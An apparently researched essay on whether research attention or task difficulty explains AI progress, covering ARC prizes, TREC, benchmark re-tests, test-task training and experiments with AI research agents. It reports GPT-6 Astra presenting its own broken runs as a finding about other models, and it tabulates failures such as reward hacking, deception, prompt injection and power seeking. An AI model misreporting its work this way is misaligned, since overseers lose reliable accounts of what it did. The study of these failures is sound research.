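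Progress was slow at first. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a 2020 contest with $20,000 in prizes attracted 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations, and this approach dominated for the next three years. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes the improvement over those years as gradual, even though two more contests offered $100,000 each. In 2024 the new ARC Prize Foundation offered more than $1 million, and the best score reached 53.5%.

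We would expect this timing if attention drives progress. But the number of teams rose by only 57% between the 2020 and 2024 contests, while the prize money grew about 50-fold, so the size of the increase in attention depends heavily on how it is measured. Deep learning also improved greatly between the contests, and the breakthrough in 2024 was test-time training, which adjusts a neural network on the examples in each new puzzle. A million-dollar prize in 2020 might therefore have achieved much less.

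The organisers then replaced the puzzles with harder ones, ARC-AGI-2, and later with ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments whose rules the player must discover. The table shows how scores changed.

| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry | 53.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
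| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 24% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models | under 1% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
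| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported the November 2026 scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

The 2025 results give a rough way to separate targeted work from general progress. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The company Poetiq then added software that made the model repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised the score to 54%. That suggests targeted work added 23 percentage points, but the cost per puzzle also rose from $0.81 to $31, so some of the gain came from spending more on computing.

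General progress may not explain all of the 31% either. A version of Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour code while solving puzzles, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. This strongly suggests that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues think such material helps models solve the puzzles, but they can't tell how much it helps or whether the developers included it on purpose. Four leading AI companies reported ARC scores for their models in 2025, so they had a reason to work on the benchmark.

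The same problem affects ARC-AGI-3. The adapted setup added about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score, but the remaining 70 could include gains from training on similar games. Both models also did well on many other tasks, so targeted work probably doesn't explain most of their success. In 2025, without the incentive of an ARC prize, similar reasoning models had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at a leading programming contest.

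Targeted work can make some progress on its own. One 2025 entry, the Tiny Recursive Model, had only 7 million parameters and no general training on text. It solved 45% of the original puzzles and 8% of ARC-AGI-2, where o3 had scored lower a few months earlier. The contest also gave entries only 12 hours on four graphics chips to solve 240 puzzles, or three minutes each, and the winner spent about $0.20 per puzzle. Contest scores therefore show what small teams can do with limited computing, and understate what was possible without those limits.

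The prize money was also tiny compared with the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The $600,000 grand prize went unclaimed after five months that year, which *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) took as strong evidence that the solution did not yet exist. The unclaimed prize was weaker evidence that the task was hard, because larger groups with far more computing power had not competed under the same rules.

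Prize organisers also choose their targets. People can solve the ARC puzzles without training, and a computer can check the answers immediately. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI can reliably automate a task when models have enough relevant knowledge and can check their answers, and that the pace then depends on how much society is willing to invest. If they are right, attention matters a great deal for tasks like ARC, but a prize might speed up progress much less on a task whose answers are hard to check.

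Like most benchmark developers, the organisers also pick tasks that current AI cannot do, so scores start near zero and have plenty of room to rise. The climb from under 1% to 79% in eight months is still remarkable, but a task picked for other reasons might have started higher and improved more slowly.

### Search engines and the TREC evaluations

Public evaluation programmes can direct attention to a task for much longer than a prize can. NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 to improve methods for searching large text collections. TREC provides shared documents, test questions and scoring methods, and participants compare their results at a workshop. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) estimate that US public support for information retrieval research came to about $29 million over two decades.

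TREC appears to have been a good investment. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners spent on TREC brought researchers at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. They thought the full benefits were much larger.

The estimate of what would have happened without TREC relied on a survey of researchers at search companies and universities. NIST considered them best able to judge whether TREC had affected their research or products. They knew the field well, but they could not observe how search would have developed without the programme. People who had benefited from TREC may also have been more willing to answer, or more inclined to give it credit.

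A control group for TREC would have been hard to find, because NIST shares the results openly and notes that its materials reach far more people than take part. Researchers outside the programme therefore benefited too, so comparing them with participants would understate TREC's effect.

The benefits in the assessment also don't measure algorithmic progress. A shared test collection saves each team the cost of building its own, which counts as a benefit even if search methods improve no faster. The money saved might pay for more research, but a return of $5 on each dollar doesn't measure how much more accurate search became.

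Even if search improved rapidly after 1992, TREC may have caused only part of the improvement. Web search grew into a large industry during TREC's first two decades, and companies had strong commercial reasons to improve it. Computers also became faster, and the web supplied far more text.

TREC's expansion into new kinds of search might allow a better test. By 2011, for example, it was working on finding information in medical notes, where doctors may describe a smoker in many ways. Researchers could compare progress on such problems before and after TREC adopted them, and against progress on similar problems it left out. But NIST, like any sponsor, may have favoured problems that looked ready for progress.

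## Gains on popular benchmarks that shrink when re-tested

In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues examined research on document search, the field that TREC was meant to advance, and concluded that the many improvements reported in published papers had not accumulated. This can happen when each paper compares its method with an old or poorly tuned one. If ten papers each beat the same old method by 5%, the field has improved by about 5%, but a reader who multiplied the ten gains would expect 63%.

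Popular tasks attract more papers and therefore more reported gains, in addition to the records that luck alone produces. Researchers can find out how much of the gain is real by retesting the methods under fairer conditions.

### Old and new methods on equal terms

A fair re-test gives old and new methods the same data, the same scoring rule, similar computing power and equal effort on tuning (the search for the settings that work best). Unequal tuning alone can create an apparent gain. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies across settings with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If researchers keep the best of 35 settings for the new method but try only one for the old, the new method will look about two points better on average.

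Several re-tests of this kind concern recommender systems, which suggest products or articles to users. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found 18 papers from four leading conferences, held between 2015 and 2018, that used deep learning to pick a short list of recommendations. They could reproduce the results of only seven. They compared those seven with simple methods, such as recommending what users with similar histories liked, and tried 35 settings for each simple method. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

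One of the six, Collaborative Memory Networks, had outperformed every rival in its original paper. The test hides one item each user chose and checks whether the program puts it among its top five suggestions. On a dataset from CiteULike, a site for saving academic papers, the neural method succeeded for 80.7% of users and the similar-users method for 82.1%. On reviews from Epinions, the neural method succeeded for 42.0% of users, while recommending the most popular items to everyone succeeded for 54.3%.

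The comparison may have favoured the simple methods slightly, because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned those themselves but ran the neural methods with the settings their inventors had reported. The inventors had chosen these settings for the same datasets, though, so the bias is probably small. The 11 papers that nobody could check weaken the evidence more. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), similarly found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

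Neural recommenders received plenty of attention in those years, so this is evidence that more papers do not reliably bring progress. It doesn't show that recommendation is too hard to improve. Authors sometimes compared a new neural method only with earlier neural methods, so they could not see that simpler alternatives were better than both. More researchers working this way would not have added much progress.

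*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) reports a similar pattern in metric learning, which trains programs to recognise that two images show the same kind of thing. Papers had reported large advances over several years, but the improvement was marginal when old and new methods were compared on equal terms. Faulty scoring can mislead researchers as badly as unequal tuning, and it has in parts of anomaly detection.

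In other cases the gain shrinks but doesn't disappear. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) re-tested optimizers, the procedures that adjust a language model's parameters during training. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. When each optimizer was tuned separately and compared at the end of training, the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. On a log scale, a 1.1-fold speedup is about a seventh of a doubling in efficiency.

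The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run, whereas the advantage of these optimizers shrank. A re-test on small models can therefore understate one innovation and overstate another. Most developers kept using AdamW despite the claims, so efficiency records based on models people built will contain little of this exaggerated progress. A tally of published speedups would include all of it.

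### New questions for old benchmarks

Equal tuning cannot correct for researchers using the same test too often. They keep changes that raise the score, and some of these may help only with that test's questions. If so, much of the gain should disappear on new questions of the same kind.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested image classifiers on new photographs that were meant to match the original test set. The classifiers scored lower on the new photographs, but their ranking held. The newer classifiers kept their lead over the older ones, and they should have lost much of it if years of reuse had fitted them to the original photographs. The scores probably fell because the new photographs were a little harder.

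This is strong evidence that intense work on a popular benchmark can produce real progress. It also makes the efficiency gains that Hernandez and Brown measured on ImageNet more credible, because the newer networks' advantage did not depend on one set of test photographs. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) cites several studies from the same period in which scores were sensitive to small changes in the test data but rankings carried over well, including from ImageNet to other image benchmarks.

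The evidence on language models is more mixed. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, with scores on newly written problems of the same kind. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that their training data included the old ones or close copies. The strongest models did about equally well on both. Memorised answers therefore inflated some reported gains, but they can't explain the success of the leading models.

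A method may also work on new photographs of the same kind without being any better at practical tasks. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested models with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% on six such tasks, such as classifying satellite images or photographs from wildlife cameras. On several of the tasks, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better.

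The results may differ from those of the earlier studies because of the datasets. Researchers often assemble benchmarks from web images to compare models, while Fang and colleagues chose images that people had collected to solve a practical problem. Progress on ImageNet seems to have carried over more reliably to the web images. On some of the practical tasks, however, data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, raised accuracy even though better network designs did not. Judging difficulty by the lack of progress from new designs would have made these tasks seem harder than they were.

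### Practice for the test

Training a language model on questions similar to those in a benchmark can raise its score, even if it has seen none of the test questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. The paper doesn't treat it as cheating, but shows that it can make newer models look much better than older ones.

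They compared 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from around then began to describe practices such as adding questions and answers to the main training data. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

where A is accuracy, C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than chance, r is the accuracy of random guessing and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

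Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra practice, using questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and other mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The practice took far less computation than the models' original training. It also reduced apparent progress since November 2023 to about a sixth, by one measure of how much accuracy newer models gained per unit of computation.

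Researchers also created the lead deliberately by training older models on the practice material. A single pass raised those models' scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the gap between old and new models.

Changing the format had a similar effect. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by taking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the options were listed and the model had to pick one, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the probability method almost eliminated their lead. The newer models' advantage came mostly from being better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than from greater knowledge.

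This preparation counts as progress if it taught the models something useful outside the test. Skill at picking one of four listed options has little use elsewhere. But the practice material for GSM8K contained hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems, and a model trained on them may be better at mathematics generally. Better training data is a form of algorithmic progress, so giving older models the same preparation could remove a real gain from the comparison.

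In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) reduced this problem by teaching the models much less. They trained each model on one problem with a known answer, then let it practise on the benchmark's questions without the answers. It was rewarded whenever its answer matched its most common answer across repeated attempts. Models that practised on only half the questions did almost equally well on the other half, so they had not just adapted to particular questions.

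Before this practice, specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model led the original by an average of 27 points, but afterwards the lead nearly vanished. The original could probably already do most of the mathematics, and specialisation had mainly made it better at showing this on a test. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a much stronger model and kept its lead. That training seems to have improved its mathematical ability as well as its familiarity with the test.

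Lack of preparation can also make a neglected task look harder than it is. Wang and Heckel tested models on a medical benchmark that involves diagnosing patients from their history, examinations and laboratory results. The models did badly at first, but after the same kind of practice they were about as accurate as doctors. Their low initial scores were therefore due more to a lack of preparation for the format than to the difficulty of diagnosis.

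Training models for each benchmark before testing them also makes their rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 without this training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time on average without the training and 88% with it. After the training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

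Targeted preparation may therefore explain much of why one model excels at science and another at mathematics, and it requires fewer resources than building a better model. However, the study included only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and left out six on which practice had unusual effects, such as no improvement for more than a fifth of the models. Tasks for which preparation is impossible or useless could follow a different pattern. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

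Developers can also prepare a model for benchmarks during its main training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that raised scores by choosing training documents similar to benchmark examples, while screening out overlap with the test questions. Models trained this way for a varied set of benchmarks had broader skills than the specialized models produced by targeting just one. The usefulness of attention to benchmarks may therefore depend on how many different tasks developers target.

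### Leaderboards and real work

Companies don't all have the same opportunity to prepare for Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4, and that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from users' votes and conversations. In experiments, even a limited amount of extra arena data raised scores on ArenaHard, a related test, by up to 112% in relative terms. Since ArenaHard uses similar questions to the arena, this gain may not extend to other uses.

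Epoch AI tried to measure practical usefulness more directly by giving models its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for a human. Both did better on clearly defined work than on work that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

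In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a large gap between the next versions. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models tested reached the standard for employees on any task. If the tasks and grading were the same in both months, Fable gained 17 points on real work and Astra gained none.

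Epoch AI's own work may suit Fable better, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI had prepared its model more narrowly for benchmarks. An overall index can hide differences between kinds of work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives the earlier versions index scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable, but software engineering scores of 164 and 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design, despite its weakness in software engineering.

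Tests on real work can also understate progress. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its collection because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If researchers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score on the remaining tasks can stay flat while the models take over more of the work.

Models have improved quickly at paid work too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work in place of a professional's. The best system completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard when the index first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. Most projects still failed, and better supporting software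 contributed to the rise. But practice with exam formats can explain little of the rise, because the projects require finished designs, videos and working web applications.

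## Experiments that vary research effort

In most of the records so far, researchers chose their own tasks and nobody logged their hours. An experimenter can avoid both problems, and rule out reverse causation, by assigning the same effort to several tasks. Any difference in progress must then come from the tasks, the way progress is scored, chance, or what people already knew.

METR ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. Its benchmark, RE-Bench, has seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster. METR had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts, and gave AI agents the same tasks. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and a score of 1 matched a strong solution METR had prepared. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly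 ahead, and with 32 hours in total over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

The gain from extra hours therefore depended on who was working as well as on the task. On the chip-programming task, one agent wrote a faster program than any of the experts. Comparing scores between tasks is riskier, because METR's solution may have been close to the best possible on one task and far from it on another. The 2024 agents are also long out of date, and newer agents keep improving their results during runs that last for days.

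### Equal effort on ten alignment failures

Some of those successors worked on AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. Each team had five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and worked for up to 48 hours. The agents surveyed the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and read each other's results before trying again.

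Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean and rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The table shows the best method for each failure.

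| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressed | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67% |
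| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect its answers | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39% |
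| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26% |

This is some of the most direct evidence that tasks differ in difficulty. Every team had the same time limit and the same kind of agent, yet the results ranged from 26% to 96%. The choice of model explains little of that range, since both extremes come from Qwen3.5-2B. Chance probably doesn't explain it either, because teams with the full system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap in two further comparisons on sycophancy, so results on the same task seem to vary by a few points rather than by 70.

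The scoring may account for more of the spread, because a geometric mean falls sharply if a method fails on even one benchmark. For example, closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 2% on a third gives a combined score of 25%. Sycophancy may therefore be hard to reduce in general, or one of its benchmarks may be unusually hard to improve on.

The failure on which teams tried the most methods improved least, and the one on which they tried the fewest improved most. This doesn't show that trying more methods hinders progress, because teams stopped early if their scores levelled off, and the reward-hacking team had almost nothing left to gain. Success can thus reduce attention, which is the opposite of researchers moving to tasks that are improving.

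The teams also didn't start with equal knowledge. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed an approach from one earlier paper. When Chen and colleagues left out the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they compared only one run with the survey to one without it. If the difference is real, earlier researchers had made the agents' task considerably easier, and a task the agents failed without any literature to draw on would have looked harder for that reason alone.

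Human researchers and the agents found different tasks hard. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours each, and tested the ideas without allowing revisions. On reward hacking, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, though the agents closed almost the whole gap. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the agents. Reward hacking may have been easy to solve by trial and error but hard to solve in one attempt. The agents' scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of many noisy measurements.

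The improvements carried over to other tests. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations that probed for bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every failure.

Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model train a stronger one. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of Anthropic's alignment training. They closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. But the agents had been optimising for the same conversations used to score the result, and those conversations covered only these ten of the many failures that production training has to address.

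### Measured effort on weak-to-strong training

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), an earlier experiment, gave agents more time on a single problem. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

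Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000.

This result shows that a large amount of effort can produce progress on a problem where earlier methods had done poorly. It is weaker evidence of how progress depends on the amount of effort, because the agents worked far more hours than the researchers and invented new methods, while the researchers tuned old ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could choose whatever happened to suit the test.

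The gain only partly carried over to other settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on checking mathematics and computer code. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on code because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were poor for code. A third method, tried with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, and they tried only one way to do it.

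Agents that started from different assigned directions improved faster and finished higher than nine that chose freely, which soon crowded into a few approaches. In the Jones law, such duplication lowers λ, the exponent for how strongly progress responds to research input. A thousand copies of one model may therefore add much less than a thousand researchers with different backgrounds. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving five agents different ideas from human researchers, so the benefit of assigning directions may depend on the problem or the model.

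### The NanoGPT speedrun

These experiments last only days, which is too short to show whether a task gets harder as people use up the easy improvements. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has results going back to 2024. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Because the hardware and the target stay the same, the training time measures efficiency directly. But the results are observational, since nobody assigned how much effort each contestant put in.

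The first entry listed in Ecosyste.ms' *modded-nanogpt* took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup in 22 months. On average, speed doubled about every 4.4 months.

Progress then slowed. The record time fell 20% over three months of 2025, which corresponds to efficiency doubling about every nine months. In June 2026, a project that uses AI to improve AI cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to a researcher's post collected by Backlist (2026). From March to June, efficiency improved at a rate that would double it only about every 20 months, though three months is too short to establish a trend.

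Later improvements also came from many small changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes the 2025 reduction to 16 changes that each saved between half a second and four seconds. Ten changed the model or its training and together saved about 19 seconds. The other six were engineering improvements that together saved about nine seconds.

The record includes neither contributors' hours nor their failed attempts, so the slowdown could mean either that each gain took more work or that interest fell. Outside research also contributed to the gains. For example, switching to FlashAttention 3, a faster way of performing one of the model's main calculations, saved about three seconds, but nearly all the work of developing it took place elsewhere.

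AI agents make it possible to log the missing effort. The AI company Prime Intellect set coding agents to work on the speedrun and published the logs of about 10,000 training runs. The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to think of new ones and needed fresh human records to keep improving. Some spent hours trying variations of the same settings. Even many more runs of this kind would probably have brought little progress.

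Researchers could also use the contest's history to better test whether later gains are harder. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turns that history into 19 tasks, in each of which an agent gets the code for one record and tries to reproduce the next improvement. Researchers could instead give agents the same number of hours from each record, without hints, and compare how much they improved the code. Agents would have an unfair advantage if their training data described the records that came after their starting point, and the early records have had the most time to spread online.

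### Long-open problems in optimisation and graph algorithms

In November 2026, AI systems solved several problems in algorithm theory that people had worked on for decades. One concerns linear programming, the search for the best plan under a set of linear constraints. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the known efficient methods could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. OpenAI's new algorithm is efficient without needing more steps for longer numbers.

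On the same day, OpenAI published a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans in a linear program form a many-sided shape, and the simplex method traditionally moves along its edges from corner to corner. The conjecture was that a reasonably short path always exists. Because the conjecture is false, this form of the simplex method cannot be efficient in every case. The result clarifies a known limit but does not provide a faster program, and Huiberts notes that practical solvers use tricks the theory leaves out.

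In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading an open online collaboration on the Hirsch problem in 2010. A second collaboration, in 2015 and 2016, worked on the sunflower conjecture, a problem in combinatorics. Both groups failed, but OpenAI later released solutions to both problems on the same day. The human attention available had evidently not been enough to solve them.

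The third problem was to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the human authors checked and simplified them. Any method has to examine every link, so further work can speed this one up only by a constant factor. Earlier methods were already close to that limit, so the practical saving is probably small.

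Matrix multiplication had an even clearer ending. The time needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, and researchers had spent decades trying to lower ω. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts that Google DeepMind brought it down to 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI to 2.25 in October. In November, OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible value. A large improvement had been available, even though slow progress had suggested that little was left.

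Expert opinion is one of the few ways to judge a problem's difficulty before anyone solves it, and here a leading expert was probably far off as well. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected a proof that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in the field. The question of whether ω exceeds 2 now has an answer, while P versus NP remains open.

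These results don't separate attention from difficulty, because the effort behind them is unknown. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI did not disclose how much computing time the Hirsch result took or how much people guided the model. A huge search might have covered possibilities that small human groups lacked the resources to search. Or the model might have produced better ideas, in which case earlier systems would have achieved nothing in the same number of hours.

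The solved problems are also a selected sample. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics from OpenAI's October release alone. A list this long makes it unlikely that the company got lucky with a few easy problems. But estimating how progress responds to AI effort would also require knowing which problems the model tried and failed to solve.

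### Checkable tasks

A computer can check a formal proof without human help, and many people think this explains why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei (2025) proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily its solutions can be verified. His five conditions are that people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), likewise considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn to do well.

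A simple calculation shows why this matters more when AI supplies the effort. Suppose each attempt at a problem costs g to produce and c to check, and succeeds with probability p. The expected cost of finding one solution is

(g + c) / p

Suppose an attempt by a person costs $100 and succeeds with probability p, and AI reduces the cost to $1 without changing p. If an expert must spend $100 checking each attempt, the expected cost per success falls from $200/p to $101/p, a reduction of about half. If a program can check each attempt for 10 cents, the expected cost falls from $100.10/p to $1.10/p, a 91-fold reduction. Cheaper attention therefore lowers the cost of success much more for tasks that are cheap to check.

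In this sense, task difficulty includes how hard an improvement is to check, since checking is part of the effort. Experiments by Chen and colleagues support this. When their agents optimised one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The agents were trying to fix the same failure in both cases, but the poorer check made real progress harder.

Tasks that are easy to check also attract more attention. Wei points out that almost every popular benchmark of the past decade meets his first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't would struggle to become popular. Researchers can publish a clear result on such a benchmark, and companies can use similar tasks for training. Checkable tasks therefore get more effort and also improve more per unit of effort, so a historical comparison will attribute the progress from both effects to just one of them.

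Even so, difficulty must depend on more than how easily a solution can be checked. All ten alignment failures had automatic scoring, and gains were very unequal even under equal time limits. Wei's law allows for this only loosely, because it predicts that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify" but gives no date, and anyone can call a task that stays unsolved impossible.

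Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they had leading AI agents do open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This supports the claim that a gap exists, but showing that it is growing would take repeated tests, which they plan to run. The experiment also can't show how much of the gap comes from the nature of open-ended work and how much from companies training their models mainly on tasks with automatic scores.

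Mathematics contains both kinds of task. A program can confirm that a proof is correct, but it has no comparable test for whether the explanation is good. When OpenAI released 372 results in October, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that a computer had verified some of the proofs but apparently almost no human had understood any of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, found one paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help.

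Neglected fields may lack good checks only because nobody has built them. Building them could be a better use of new money than paying for more attempts. Wen and colleagues argue that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research.

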